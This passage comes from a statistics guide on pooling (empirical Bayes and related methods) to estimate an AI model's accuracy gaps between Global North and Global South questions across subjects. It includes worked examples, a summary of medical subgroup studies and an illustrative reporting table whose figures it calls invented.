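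Suppose a model's observed gap in trade is −25 points with a standard error of 15, which is about what one would get from 19 questions per region at 70% accuracy. The average gap over all subjects is +8 points, and the spread is 6. The weight on the trade result is 36/(36 + 225) = 0.14, so the pooled gap is

8 + 0.14 × (−25 − 8) = about +3 points

The apparent southern lead is now a small northern lead, but the 95% interval runs from about −7 to +14, so a moderate southern lead is still possible.

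The correction is large because extreme results are common in small samples. If eight subjects all had standard errors of 15 points, with the same average and spread, the lowest of the eight observed gaps would typically be about −15 points, even though the true gaps would rarely be below −4.

The researcher has to estimate the spread of the true gaps from the data. If all subjects have similar standard errors, one can subtract the average squared standard error from the variance of the observed gaps to account for the variation that sampling error adds. This is unreliable with only eight subjects. If the true spread is 6 points and each standard error is 10, the result is zero or negative about 36% of the time. Setting the spread to zero would then give every subject the same estimated gap. A Bayesian model that allows for uncertainty about the spread is safer.

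Analysts should also pool the gaps rather than the two regions' accuracies. If fewer questions are about the South, pulling both accuracies towards a common average moves the southern figure more, which artificially narrows the gap.

#### How well pooling works for small groups

Researchers have tested pooling on AI systems in medicine, where the small groups are combinations of age, sex and race. In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) fitted a second statistical model to the scores produced by a medical prediction system. They used it to estimate the system's performance in each group, so that the estimate for a small group also drew on data from similar groups.

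They tried this on a simulated heart disease risk task with a population of five million, and on 96,229 real hospital admissions of people with diabetes. In both, they drew small samples and compared the estimates with results from the full data. In all six versions of the simulation, at least one of their statistical models was more accurate than using each group's data alone, and the improvement was largest for the smallest groups. The models' confidence intervals were slightly too narrow.

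Herlihy and colleagues repeated the comparison on the diabetes data with more methods. They drew 20 samples of 5,000 admissions and divided each into 32 groups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 people.

| Method | Accuracy of estimates | 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Each group's own data | Poor for small groups | About right |
| Model-based metrics (the 2021 method) | Less accurate than the methods below | Too narrow |
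| James–Stein (a classic pooling formula) | Much better, especially for small groups | Not tested |
| Empirical Bayes (the pooling formula above) | Much better, slightly the best for large groups | Not tested |
| Structured regression (their own method) | Much better, usually the best for small groups | About right, and up to 20% narrower |

The simple formula therefore did about as well as more elaborate methods. Structured regression has the advantage of giving reliable intervals, and it can use other information about each group. These results come from predicting hospital readmissions, so they don't show how much pooling would help with geographic gaps. Eight subject areas also give much less information about the spread than 32 groups.

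#### Can pooling hide a real exception?

The model may really do better on Southern questions in trade. The formula assumes that true gaps follow a normal distribution with a mean of +8 points and a standard deviation of 6. A true gap of −25 points would be 5.5 standard deviations below the mean, so this assumption almost rules it out before any answers are examined. Yet subjects can differ for real reasons. For example, the answers to Southern questions may be easy to guess in only one subject.

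Miller and colleagues show that this concern is justified. When performance depended on particular combinations of characteristics, a statistical model that omitted those combinations was much less accurate than estimates from each group's own data, even for some of the larger groups. They could detect the problem by checking the model's predictions on held-out data, and they advise returning to the unpooled estimates if those predictions are poor.

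Nineteen questions per region are too few to distinguish a real exception from chance, with or without pooling. As questions are added, the pooled estimate moves towards the observed gap. The table still shows the observed gap of −25 points.

| Questions per region, roughly | Standard error | Pooled gap |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 15 | +3 |
| 66 | 8 | −4 |
| 260 | 4 | −15 |
| 1,050 | 2 | −22 |

A real exception would therefore become visible with a few hundred questions. Until then, researchers should publish the observed gap beside the pooled one, so readers can see which subjects' estimates changed most and might deserve a larger test. If researchers have a known reason to expect an exception, they should preferably analyse that subject separately or include the reason in the regression. They can also replace the normal curve with a heavier-tailed one, which pulls clear exceptions less strongly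 toward the average.

### A reporting template

The table below shows the four-subject example from the start of this section. The last column gives the gap for the country-blind baseline, which uses the same answer for every country. These figures are also invented.

| Subject | North right | South right | Gap (95% interval) | Holm-corrected p-value | Baseline gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 16 of 20 | 11 of 20 | +25 (−4 to +49) | 0.70 | 0 |
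| Law | 12 of 20 | 7 of 20 | +25 (−5 to +50) | 0.70 | +5 |
| Education | 17 of 20 | 14 of 20 | +15 (−11 to +39) | 0.90 | +10 |
| Regulation | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 | +5 (−24 to +33) | 1.00 | −10 |

A real report should add the number of countries in each cell and use intervals and tests that allow for clustering. The accompanying text could read:

After allowing for subject, the model was more accurate on Global North questions than on Global South questions (common odds ratio 2.2, 95% interval 1.1 to 4.3; Mantel–Haenszel test, p = 0.02). The average gap was 17.5 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for the country-blind baseline. No subject had a significant gap after Holm's correction. The gaps did not differ significantly between subjects (Breslow–Day test, p = 0.73), but there were too few questions to rule out large differences. For example, the gap in health could be anywhere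 from 21 points smaller to 61 points larger than the gap in regulation.
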